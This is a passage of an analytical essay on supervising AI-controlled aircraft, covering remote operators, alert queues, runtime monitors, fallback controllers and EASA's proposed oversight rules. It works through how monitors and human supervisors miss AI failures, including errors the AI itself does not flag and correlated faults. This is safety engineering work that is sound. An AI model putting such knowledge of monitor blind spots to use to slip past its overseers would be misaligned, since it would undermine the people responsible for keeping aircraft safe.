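All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on this flight, had pointed out the TCAS command to climb, and the pilot in command had answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had less information than the crew may have assumed. He was working alone, and maintenance that night had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar display and his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

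Simulations by the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had accurately followed their first TCAS instructions. This is strong evidence that people died because one crew followed the controller's instruction instead, but not that the crew was reckless. Learmount, writing for Flight International, found pilots from several countries who said they would probably have made the same choice. Russian authorities confirmed that Russian practice put a controller's instructions first, whereas Western European and North American practice put TCAS first. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes.

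The installed version of TCAS also had a weakness, because it kept instructing the Boeing's crew to descend once the Tupolev was descending too. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the instructions and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the new one.

### Design features behind the different outcomes

| System | Limit on its action | What triggers it | What the crew can do |
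|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | One recovery manoeuvre | Predicted flight path and terrain map | Cancel it from the stick |
| Autoland | None short of landing | Button, or no response from the pilot | Disconnect the autopilot |
| A330 envelope protection | 10° of elevator in the Qantas case | Three sensors, with a gap in the comparison | Nothing for up to 2.8 seconds |
| Original MCAS | Each push limited, but not their number | One sensor | Trim against it, or cut out the motor |

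These are only a few cases, and other differences between the aircraft could also explain some of the outcomes. Qantas 72 and MCAS are the most useful comparison because both began with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading and both systems pushed the nose down. On the A330, each push ended within about three seconds and the captain's controls worked again. On the 737 MAX, the pushes accumulated until the crew could no longer hold the aircraft level. A limit on a system's authority should therefore cover everything it can do during a flight, including repeated actions.

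Several independent sensors help only if the software compares them properly. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS did not compare them. The A330 had three and compared them, but a gap of a fraction of a second in the checks let a false value through.

The share of activations that are false depends on both how often the system is needed and how reliable its sensors are. Suppose an airliner needs an automatic push once in ten million flight hours, and a faulty sensor triggers one once in a million. Ten out of every eleven activations will then be false, even though the sensor is quite reliable. Auto GCAS is less prone to this problem because fighter pilots get into real danger more often and the system activates only when the evidence of a coming crash is very strong.

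An override works only if the pilot understands what is happening, has time to act, and has a control that makes the aircraft safe again. The first Lion Air crew stopped MCAS, but the second did not identify the problem in time. The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches, but using them left the aircraft out of trim. The captain of Qantas 72 had no immediate override but did not need one, because the computers released the elevators before the aircraft was in danger of crashing.

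An override also does little good if the person using it has worse information than the machine. The Überlingen crew understood both the controller's and the TCAS instructions and had time to follow either, but they trusted the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instruction. An override by a remote supervisor carries the same risk whenever the supervisor has less information about the situation than the aircraft's sensors provide.

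## How a remote person supervises a Level 3A system

At Level 3A, a remote operator overrides the system only after an alert, so the operator has usually been attending to something else when an intervention begins. Unlike a pilot on board, the operator can't feel a jolt or hear an engine change, and has to work out from a screen what has gone wrong, what the aircraft is already doing about it, and whether to intervene. The operator has to do this before the aircraft comes to harm.

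### The supervision loop and its time limit

Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a construction crane that is missing from its map. The crane is 1,200 metres away when it comes into the camera's view, so the drone will hit it in 60 seconds if it keeps its course and speed. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The drone's software recognises that something blocks the route | 5 |
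| Alert | The warning crosses the link and appears on the operator's display | 1 |
| Awareness | The operator notices it, opens that drone's view and works out the situation | 20 |
| Decision | The operator chooses to stop the drone | 8 |
| Command | The operator enters the command and the link carries it | 2 |
| Response | The drone brakes to a hover | 4 |
| **Total** | | **40** |

Supervision can prevent the collision only if

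t(detection) + t(alert) + t(awareness) + t(decision) + t(command) + t(response) < t(harm),

where t(harm) runs from the moment the problem first becomes detectable. Here 40 is less than 60, which leaves a margin of 20 seconds. If the drone flew twice as fast, it would reach the crane in 30 seconds and the operator's command would come too late.

The condition has to hold for slow responses as well as average ones. The steps other than awareness take 20 seconds in total, which leaves the operator at most 40 seconds to understand the situation. If operators take 20 seconds on average but more than 40 in one case out of ten, the drone hits the crane in those cases.

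Some hazards develop too fast for a remote person to help. If a drone and a helicopter are 1,200 metres apart and closing at 80 metres per second, they will meet in 15 seconds. That is less time than the person needs just to understand the alert, so the drone has to avoid the helicopter by itself. A remote person is much more useful for slower problems, such as a closed landing site, worsening weather or a battery that is draining too fast.

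Designers can also give the operator more time to decide. A drone can hover as soon as it detects uncertainty about its route, which gives the operator minutes instead of seconds, and an aeroplane can circle. The AI has then already taken the urgent safety action, and the person only decides what happens next. This is probably the easiest way to make remote supervision work, but it depends on the AI detecting its own uncertainty.

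### How people perform when they take over or keep watch

Most research on the awareness step comes from studies of car drivers. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed and prompted them to resume control from the automation when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been reading. They might have been quicker in an emergency, but they were already sitting in the right vehicle and facing the road, whereas a fleet operator first has to find out which aircraft needs help. The wide spread is more relevant to aviation than the average because a design must allow enough time for the slowest responses.

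Keeping people constantly alert is not a realistic way to shorten this step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps, and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that, although the task required only attention.

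Reliable automation seems to make the problem worse when people have other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. In a second experiment, participants whose only job was to watch the gauges did well even with constant reliability.

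The automation in that study failed far more often than any certified aircraft system would, so its detection rates can't be applied to aviation. But an operator whose system fails once in several months has even less reason to check it, so the detection rate in aviation could well be lower.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that complacency about automation affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors. People miss problems that the automation does not flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The same paper cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An alert with a persuasive explanation could therefore shorten the decision step and make the decision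 worse.

Level 3A avoids part of the vigilance problem because the operator is supposed to wait for alerts and need not watch every aircraft. The experiments on monitoring apply mainly to failures that trigger no alert.

### One operator and many aircraft

The crane example assumed that the operator was free when the alert arrived. An operator who supervises a fleet may be busy with another aircraft, and the wait uses up part of the same 60 seconds.

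A simple queue shows how quickly this becomes a problem. In this illustrative example, each aircraft raises an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes the operator three minutes on average. Twenty aircraft produce ten alerts an hour, or 30 minutes of work, so the operator is busy half the time. If alerts arrive at random, their durations vary randomly and the operator takes them in order, queueing theory gives

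mean wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With s = 3 minutes and ρ = 0.5, the mean wait is 3 minutes. The last column below shows how many alerts would wait longer than the 20-second margin in the crane example.

| Aircraft | Operator busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 26 seconds | 11% |
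| 10 | 25% | 1 minute | 23% |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 47% |
| 30 | 75% | 9 minutes | 73% |
| 36 | 90% | 27 minutes | 89% |

Going from 20 to 30 aircraft increases the operator's work by 50% but triples the wait. At 40 aircraft the operator would have no spare time, and the queue would keep growing. Even with five aircraft, about one alert in nine would come too late to save a drone from the crane. An operator who looks idle most of the day can therefore still be too busy to deal with an urgent problem.

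The mean waits would be half as long if every alert took exactly three minutes. Sharing work also shortens waits, which a limit stated only as aircraft per operator does not account for. Two operators who jointly supervise 40 aircraft have the same ratio as one operator with 20, but their mean wait is one minute instead of three, because an alert waits only when both are busy.

Operators could also deal with urgent alerts first. If one alert in twenty is urgent and the operator interrupts any non-urgent work to handle it, only 2.5% of urgent alerts from the 20-aircraft fleet will arrive while the operator is handling another urgent one. But this depends on the alerts being labelled correctly, and at Level 3A the system itself would usually label them. The operator also has to switch attention abruptly and later remember what was left unfinished.

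Assuming that alerts arrive at random is the most optimistic choice, because a thunderstorm or a failure in a shared navigation service could affect every aircraft at once. If all 20 aircraft raised an alert at the same time, the last would wait 57 minutes. The worst plausible burst of alerts therefore matters more for a fleet than the number of alerts in an average hour.

People also begin to make mistakes before they run out of time. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets in flight. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16. The results suggested that performance declines when an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time, which would happen above 28 aircraft in the illustrative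 fleet. Redirecting missiles differs from rescuing drones, so 70% is a reasonable warning level for planning, but it does not establish that a fleet below it is safe.

### Problems that raise no alert

The loop depends on its first step, and at Level 3A the system that made the mistake may also be the one that has to report it. The drone's vision model could mistake the crane for part of a distant building and report a clear route with high confidence. The operator would then see a normal display for the full 60 seconds, so a faster link or better training would not help.

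A regular message confirming that the aircraft is healthy doesn't solve this either. It shows that the computer is running and the link works, but a computer whose model of the world is wrong can send the same message just as reliably.

Developers can make the system more sensitive so that it raises an alert at the first sign of doubt, but this adds false alarms. Suppose a dangerous problem occurs once in 1,000 flight hours. The 20-aircraft fleet flies that much in 50 hours of operation, during which the operator handles about 500 alerts. If only one of them signals a dangerous problem, the operator will be used to dismissing alerts by the time it arrives.

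A company has an incentive to make the system less sensitive. If each aircraft raised an alert every four hours instead of every two, the mean wait would fall from three minutes to one, or the operator could supervise twice as many aircraft. These figures would look better even if the system failed to report some real problems, so evidence about response times is incomplete without evidence about the problems it missed.

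The operator may still learn of some of these problems when an air traffic controller or someone on the ground calls to report a drone flying strangely. Such a call helps only if the operator is allowed to intervene without an alert, and EASA's definition of Level 3A is unclear about that.

### When the link fails

Ordinary delay on the link is a minor problem for this kind of supervision. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel from the aircraft to the ground. That delay would make it hard to steer the aircraft by hand, but it is short compared with the 20 seconds an operator might need to understand an alert.

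Losing the link is much more serious. If the connection from the aircraft to the ground fails, the operator receives no alert. If the connection in the other direction fails, the operator may see the problem but cannot send a command. The aircraft has to detect the loss and act without help, usually by returning home, flying to a safe place or landing.

The system also needs a limit on how long it waits for a command. In the crane example, the operator's command would normally reach the drone 31 seconds after the drone detects the problem, and the drone has to start braking within 51 seconds of detection. A timer that stopped the drone after 40 seconds without a command would give the operator a little extra time and still prevent the collision. A timer shorter than 31 seconds would usually stop the drone before the operator's command arrived, and one longer than 51 seconds would act too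 late. The timer also protects against a collision when the operator is busy or has left the desk.

The lost-link procedure can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its stored procedure. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

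Many aircraft in a fleet can lose their links at once if they share a mobile network, a satellite or a control centre. They would then all start their lost-link procedures together and might head for the same landing sites. A storm or an electrical fault can also cause both a flight problem and a lost link, so an applicant should not assume that the link will be as reliable in an emergency as on an ordinary day.

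### Remotely supervised aircraft in practice

Companies already supervise aircraft remotely, although mostly small drones. In the United States, Zipline and UPS received approval in 2023 to deliver packages beyond the operator's view without posting observers along the route. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA still largely prohibited such flights in August 2025, although it had exempted several companies.

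The FAA has proposed replacing these exemptions with a regulation called Part 108. It would cover drones of up to 599 kilograms that fly, in most cases, no higher than 400 feet. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December 2026. Part 108 is still a proposal, so its final text may differ from the version the FAA published in August 2025.

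That version assumes a small role for the person on the ground. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules part 108 explained* (2025) describes mostly autonomous flights with "very little to no involvement" from the supervisor. It quotes the FAA's reasoning that pilot certification "should not be required" because it does not suit such operations. Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the proposal moves responsibility for safety from an individual remote pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and "flight coordinators" would oversee the flights.

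The proposal sets no universal number of drones per person. Nilsson writes that a company could not assign a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would assess plans to fly multiple drones case by case. This approach fits the queueing example better than a fixed ratio would, because a safe number depends on how often the aircraft need help and how many need it at once. It also requires the company to produce good evidence on both, and the FAA to be able to judge that evidence.

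The proposal does limit the size of some fleets. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* distinguishes permits, for lower-risk operations with limited fleets, from certificates, for riskier ones. According to Nilsson's summary, a package-delivery permit covers at most 100 aircraft. At the illustrative rate of one three-minute alert per aircraft every two hours, 100 drones would produce two and a half hours of work every hour. A company would need at least four coordinators to keep each one busy less than 70% of the time.

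Avoiding collisions with other aircraft is the hardest task for a remote coordinator because there is so little time to act. Part 108 would partly address this by changing who gives way. Ryan reports that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones under certain conditions. A pilot may not see a small drone in time to yield. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

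Part 108 would not let drones carry people, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) points out. Companies that want to fly passengers without a pilot on board need a different route to approval, and China has gone furthest in approving such flights. The EH216-S, from the Chinese company EHang, is a small electric aircraft with two passenger seats and no pilot's controls. It flies pre-programmed routes while staff at a ground centre monitor it and can intervene. China's aviation regulator approved the design in October 2023, and in March 2025 it issued the first certificates allowing operators to carry paying passengers.

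Wisk, a US company owned by Boeing, is seeking FAA approval for a four-passenger air taxi without a pilot. It plans for "multi-vehicle supervisors" on the ground to oversee several aircraft each and take control if necessary. Wisk first flew the current design in December 2025, an early step towards certification that provides little evidence about how well one person can supervise several aircraft with passengers on board.

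These projects show that regulators will accept remote supervision, but they provide less evidence about supervising AI. Wisk describes its decision-making software as deterministic and based on procedures, and an aircraft does not need a trained model to follow a programmed route. EASA's AI levels would not apply to such automation. A conventional system can fail without raising an alert, but its developers can state in advance which conditions will trigger one. This is much harder to do for a model that may not detect its own errors.

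### What EASA's draft asks of remote oversight

In Proposed Issue 03, EASA calls this alert-based arrangement "remote oversight", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, and intends it to satisfy the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The draft is not in force, and EASA still listed it as proposed in September.

EASA's paper for the September conference of Asia-Pacific authorities gives a better idea of what an applicant might have to show. EASA wants a "clear and workable human role" that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation.

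The question about realism is the hardest to answer. In the example fleet of 20 aircraft, the operator can manage the work in a normal hour but not when a storm triggers 20 alerts at once. An applicant could answer with response times, including the slowest, measured in trials where operators handled bursts of alerts, lost links and failures the system did not report. The conference paper sets no maximum response time or maximum number of aircraft per operator, so the applicant would have to justify both for its own operation.

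Recovery also deserves more attention than it usually gets. The operator can stop the drone in front of the crane with one command, but the drone is then hovering on a draining battery and can no longer follow its route. If the operator has to fly it out by hand, the company needs people who can still do that after months of handling routine alerts. If the AI flies it out, the operator is again relying on the system that just required intervention.

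## Monitors and fallback controls in place of a person

At Level 3B, there is no human supervisor to stop the drone before it hits the crane. If the AI steers towards the crane, the drone's own equipment has to detect the danger and take control away from the AI. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It needs an AI controller, a runtime monitor that checks it during operation, a switch, and a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust to keep the aircraft safe.

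The fallback can be less capable than the AI. The AI might deliver a parcel to a balcony, while the fallback only lands the drone in the nearest clear field. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental and separates capability from authority. The AI proposes actions, but it has the authority to carry them out only while the monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation still hold.

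### One cycle, and when to switch

Imagine an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second while a trained model steers it along the centreline using a camera. The system repeats this cycle several times a second:

1. The model estimates the aircraft's position from the latest image and proposes a steering command.
2. The monitor gets the position from a different source, such as satellite navigation, and predicts where the command would take the aircraft.
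3. If the fallback could still keep the aircraft on the pavement from there, the switch passes the command to the nosewheel.
4. If not, the switch disconnects the AI and connects the fallback, which brakes to a stop.

The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches the edge, because braking takes distance. If the aircraft is heading towards the edge at an angle θ and keeps that heading while it brakes, it needs a sideways margin of at least

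(v·t + v²/2a) × sin θ,

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and an angle of 10 degrees, the margin is 5.2 metres. If the monitor waited until the wheels were 3 metres from the edge, it would detect the error, the switch would work, the fallback would brake exactly as designed, and the aircraft would still end up on the grass.

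At twice the speed, the aircraft needs 19.1 metres to stop. At the original speed on a slippery surface that halves the deceleration, it needs 9.6 metres. Like Auto GCAS, the monitor therefore can't use a fixed distance and has to calculate it from the current speed and a cautious estimate of the braking. But very wide margins will make the monitor stop aircraft that are in no danger.

Flight is harder than taxiing because the fallback can't stop the aeroplane in the air. It has to bring the aeroplane to a condition it can maintain, such as level flight at a safe height, and then find somewhere to land with the remaining fuel.

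### The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed this arrangement in the 1990s and called it the Simplex architecture. They wanted to let engineers upgrade control software without endangering the system it controlled. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft had new, complex software for normal flight control and a secondary controller based on the simpler, well-understood control laws of the older 747.

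Simplex makes the verification problem smaller. Engineers have to prove that the monitor will detect a problem in time, that the switch will work and that the fallback can recover from any state in which it might take over, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right. This is attractive for trained models, which nobody can verify line by line, but it helps only if the monitor, switch and fallback are simple enough to verify.

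ASTM International, a standards body, applied the idea to drones in 2017 in its standard F3269, which it extended to aircraft systems in general in 2021. F3269 calls the AI the "complex function" and the fallback a "recovery control function". It also includes an input manager, which checks the sensor data that the monitor and the recovery functions rely on. An aircraft can have several recovery functions, for example one that levels the wings and another that lands, and designers must then decide which one takes over in each situation. The complex function can remain at a low level of assurance if the parts around it meet the level required for the hazard.

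F3269 is an industry standard, not law, so an applicant would still have to persuade EASA that the design meets the certification requirements. EASA's guidance allows for such designs. Issue 02 included a building block called AI safety risk mitigation, for cases where learning assurance and explanations of the model's behaviour leave too much risk. One method EASA anticipated was monitoring the AI's output in real time and handing over to a traditional backup. In its September conference paper, EASA applied similar reasoning to AI tools on the ground, which an organisation may not need to qualify if it fully and independently verifies their outputs.

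### How much safety a monitor adds

A runtime-assured system can cause harm in three ways. The AI fails and the monitor misses it. The monitor catches the failure, but the fallback then fails. Or the monitor switches needlessly and the fallback fails, although the AI was working. Adding up the three gives the hazard rate:

λ(1 − c) + λ·c·q + f·q

λ is the rate of dangerous AI failures, c is the share of them that the monitor catches, q is the chance that the fallback fails when it takes over, and f is the rate of needless switches to the fallback. The illustrative values are λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, c = 0.999, q = 10⁻⁴ and f = 10⁻³ per hour.

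| Path to harm | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses an AI failure | 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The monitor catches it, but the fallback fails | 10⁻⁴ × 0.999 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The monitor switches needlessly and the fallback fails | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | | **2.1 × 10⁻⁷** |

The AI alone would fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, so the monitor and fallback make the system almost 500 times safer. But false alarms account for nearly half of the remaining risk, so making the monitor more sensitive can increase the total risk. If the developers reduced missed failures tenfold but caused ten times as many needless switches, the total would rise to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, roughly five times worse. Allowing ten times as many missed failures in order to cut needless switches tenfold would give the same total, because missed failures would then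 dominate. Improving the fallback has no such trade-off. With q = 10⁻⁵, the total falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from missed failures.

These results assume that the AI and the fallback fail independently. The formula uses the same q after a real AI failure as after a false alarm, which is correct only if whatever caused the AI to fail does not also make the fallback more likely to fail. Heavy icing could obscure the camera and also make the aircraft harder to control. A fault in a shared sensor, power supply or processor could also affect both systems. If the fallback failed in one of every hundred cases where the AI had already failed, the second path alone would contribute 10⁻⁶ per hour and the total would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

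The value of c also has to hold for the failures that occur in service. A monitor might catch 99.9% of the faults its developers inserted in a simulator but a far smaller share of those nobody foresaw. Unforeseen faults are also the most likely to have survived training and testing, so a value measured in simulation is probably too high.

The monitor can also fail unnoticed, since it does nothing visible while the AI works. If it is out of action for an average of one flight hour in every thousand, the rate of missed failures doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Designers can reduce this rate by testing the monitor automatically before each flight. The formula leaves out any harm from switching needlessly to a fallback that works as designed. This omission is reasonable if the fallback is to stop on a taxiway, but much less so if it is to land in a field.

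### Recognising unfamiliar images

The taxi monitor can check the aircraft's position against satellite navigation, but for many AI tasks the aircraft has no such second source. A camera system that looks for other aircraft, for example, gives the same output when the sky is empty as when the model has missed an aircraft. The monitor then has to test whether the input image is of a kind the model can handle. EASA covered both runtime monitoring and this kind of input check in an Innovation Network report on visual traffic detection.

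The monitor can do part of the check simply by comparing measurable conditions, such as image brightness, with the limits in the ODD. Researchers have flight-tested a monitor of this type for an air taxi that uses a camera to detect people at the landing site. It combined several smaller monitors, each checking different parameters, and also detected images unlike the training data.

This last task, called out-of-distribution detection, is much harder. A detector gives each image an unfamiliarity score, based for example on the model's confidence or on how far the model's internal values are from those it produced in training. The monitor rejects any image that scores above a threshold chosen by the developers. Researchers often measure detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%,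 and a perfect detector 100%.

In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang and colleagues compared many detectors of unfamiliar images on networks trained with ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. One of the best methods that work on an already trained network scored about 96% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only about 78% when they were similar. The similar cases probably matter more in aviation. A camera image that shows only static is easy to reject, but a runway with unusual markings looks much like the runways in the training data and could still mislead the model.

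Even a good detector can produce far too many false alarms. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. To keep needless switches to the 10⁻³ per hour in the example above, it could wrongly reject only about one image in 36 million.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring ten rejections in a row before the system switches. But the same patch of glare can stay in view for several seconds and trigger all ten rejections, so false alarms fall much less than they would if errors on successive images were independent. Waiting also takes a second, during which the taxiing aircraft would drift another 1.7 metres towards the edge, so the monitor would need a wider margin.

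An out-of-distribution detector can be excellent at flagging unfamiliar images and still miss most of the model's dangerous errors, because models sometimes handle unfamiliar images correctly and fail on images that look ordinary. A high detection score therefore does not guarantee a high c. Checks that compare the model's output with an independent measurement detect errors more directly, and designers should use them wherever the aircraft has such a measurement.

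### Taxi and flight tests

Boeing developed an experimental neural network that tracks a runway's centreline from camera images, and several teams studied it for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Fremont, Chiu, Margineantu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which it failed, and found cases where the aircraft strayed far from the centreline and some where it left the runway. Retraining the network using what they had learned removed several of these failures, but not all.

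In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer, Amundson, Sattigeri and colleagues (2020) assumed instead that some defects would remain. They surrounded a taxiing network with several different monitors in an architecture based on F3269. Their demonstration system kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. This shows that the architecture can work, but not how often it would fail, because a demonstration with known defects cannot measure c for unknown ones.

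Boeing later worked with EASA on automated taxiing. Inside Unmanned Systems describes a concept that uses lidar (laser distance measurement) to detect obstacles and can add cameras to classify them. The flight crew monitors the system and can override or disconnect it at any time. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated experimental machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety, using a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. The aim was to work out what regulators should require of such systems.

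The most demanding flights have used the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing autonomy software. DARPA announced in 2024 that AI had flown the X-62 in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. These pilots were the human fallback that Level 3B removes.

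A later series on the same aircraft tested an automatic safeguard. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 with a filter that corrects unsafe commands gradually instead of switching abruptly. It uses a mathematical tool called a control barrier function. In a simple version, h is the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, and the filter allows only commands that satisfy

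dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a constant that the designers choose. With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the minimum may descend at up to 100 metres per second. At 100 metres above it, the limit is 10 metres per second, and at the minimum altitude the aircraft may not descend at all. The pilot or AI has almost full freedom far from the boundary and loses it progressively closer in. A real aircraft also takes time to pull up, so a practical filter has to account for the recovery as well. The X-62's filter did this by blending the pilot's inputs with those of a backup controller.

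The filter passed all 14 test points, including deliberate attempts to break the safety limits. A human pilot supplied the commands, so the flights tested the filter and not an AI controller. A pilot trying to break the limits may be a harder test of the filter than an AI that usually stays within them, so the small number of tests is the bigger limitation. Even if the 14 test points had been a random sample of real situations, a filter that failed in 19% of such situations would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test.

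### Why steering is easier to monitor than a diversion

All these tests involve actions with limits that engineers can write down. A taxiing aircraft must stay on the pavement, and a flying one must stay above a certain height. The monitor can measure the relevant distance, a mistake shows up within seconds, and the fallback can take an obviously safer action.

No sensor measures whether an AI has chosen the right airport for a diversion. The AI might have to pick between an airport 20 minutes away, with a thunderstorm approaching, and another 45 minutes away in clear weather. The right choice depends on the forecast, the fuel, the condition of the aircraft and whether a passenger urgently needs a hospital. A mistake may become apparent only when the aircraft arrives and can no longer reach the other airport.

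A monitor can still rule out some bad choices by checking that the runway is long enough, the airport is open, the wind is within limits and the aircraft will arrive with enough fuel in reserve. But both airports in the example might pass all those checks. To determine which is better, the monitor would have to evaluate the same factors as the AI. It would then need to be about as capable as the AI and would lose the simplicity that made it trustworthy.

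The fallback has a similar problem. Garmin's Autoland shows that conventional software can select an airport and land the aircraft there, so a fallback for diversions is feasible. But the monitor would still need a rule for when to use the conventional choice instead of the AI's. If it always used the conventional choice, the AI would be redundant. If it intervened only when the AI broke a hard limit, a poor decision within the limits would still be carried out.

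Designers can make a monitor more effective by keeping decisions reversible for longer. For example, the monitor could require the aircraft to keep enough fuel to reach a second airport until shortly before landing, which turns part of the judgement into a measurable limit. This protects against a closed runway or a wrong forecast, but not against a decision that delays a passenger's treatment by 25 minutes. The case for leaving that kind of decision unsupervised depends mostly on evidence about the AI itself.

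### The "operational oversight system" in EASA's draft

EASA had a technical replacement for the supervisor in mind well before it published the June draft. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a 2024 presentation by Soudain, the head of the agency's AI programme, assigned "human-AI supervision" to Level 3A and "unsupervised automation safety risk mitigation" to Level 3B. It also showed "autonomous AI", with a question mark, as a possible further level for future work if it proved acceptable under the AI Act.

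*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft proposes delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" emulates human oversight. The essay does not specify what the system would watch, what it could do, how EASA would judge its independence or whether it could contain AI. The rest of this account is therefore inferred from what a supervisor does at Level 3A and from the existing rules for aircraft systems.

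A system that emulates a supervisor would need information about the whole operation, including some that the AI does not provide. A runtime monitor for a camera model can detect that the image is too dark, but a person overseeing the flight would also notice a battery draining too fast, a closure of the airspace ahead or a drone that has circled the same block four times. The oversight system could use ordinary runtime monitors as sources, much as the operator at Level 3A uses alerts.

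The monitor would also need some power to act, because a system that could only record problems would not replace a person who can override the AI. The natural minimum is the power to order a hold, a return, a landing or a switch to the fallback. Designers could go further and let it choose a new route or destination, but that kind of judgement is hard to monitor, and nothing above the monitor would catch its mistakes.

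Independence is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Separate sensors, processors and power supplies protect against hardware failures, but two teams can still make the same design mistake. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two models trained on the same images might share even more failures, since a situation missing from the data would be new to both. An applicant would therefore have to show that the oversight system uses different information or a different method, not just that another team built it.

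A trained model could be a useful overseer because simple rules cannot recognise every unusual situation that a person would. But it would need its own learning assurance, and its errors would be as hard to predict as those of the AI it oversees. An overseer that provides the main protection against a catastrophe would also normally need DAL A or B, which Issue 02 initially rules out for items inside an AI component. EASA wrote that limit for Levels 1 and 2 and may change it for Level 3.

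A mixed design would avoid much of this difficulty. Conventional software would enforce the hard limits, and a trained model would detect subtler problems but could only trigger a switch to the conventional fallback. The model could then do harm only by triggering needless switches. With the fallback from the earlier example, one needless switch every hundred hours would add 10⁻⁶ per hour to the hazard rate, so the model would need a low false-alarm rate even in this restricted role.

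People would still have to review the system's performance between flights. In its September conference paper, EASA suggested asking how an organisation detects degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. With the example values, a fleet that flies 300,000 hours a year would record about 300 needless switches and 30 dangerous AI failures that the monitor caught. Engineers could study these and correct their estimates within a year. A failure would go undetected only about once in 33 years, so the fleet's service record would provide very little evidence about failures that the oversight system cannot detect.

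## Failure-rate targets with and without a supervisor

A human supervisor, like a runtime monitor, catches some of the AI's dangerous failures and misses others. Suppose an AI fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and a remote supervisor misses one of these failures in a hundred. Harm then occurs at a rate of

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Without the supervisor, the rate goes back up to 10⁻⁵. The supervised operation would meet EASA's target for a hazardous failure condition, but the unsupervised operation would meet only the target for a major one. These rates, like those in the examples below, are illustrative.

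The calculation overstates the supervisor's benefit because it assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to catch every failure and never harms a flight that was going well.

### Silent failures and bad conditions

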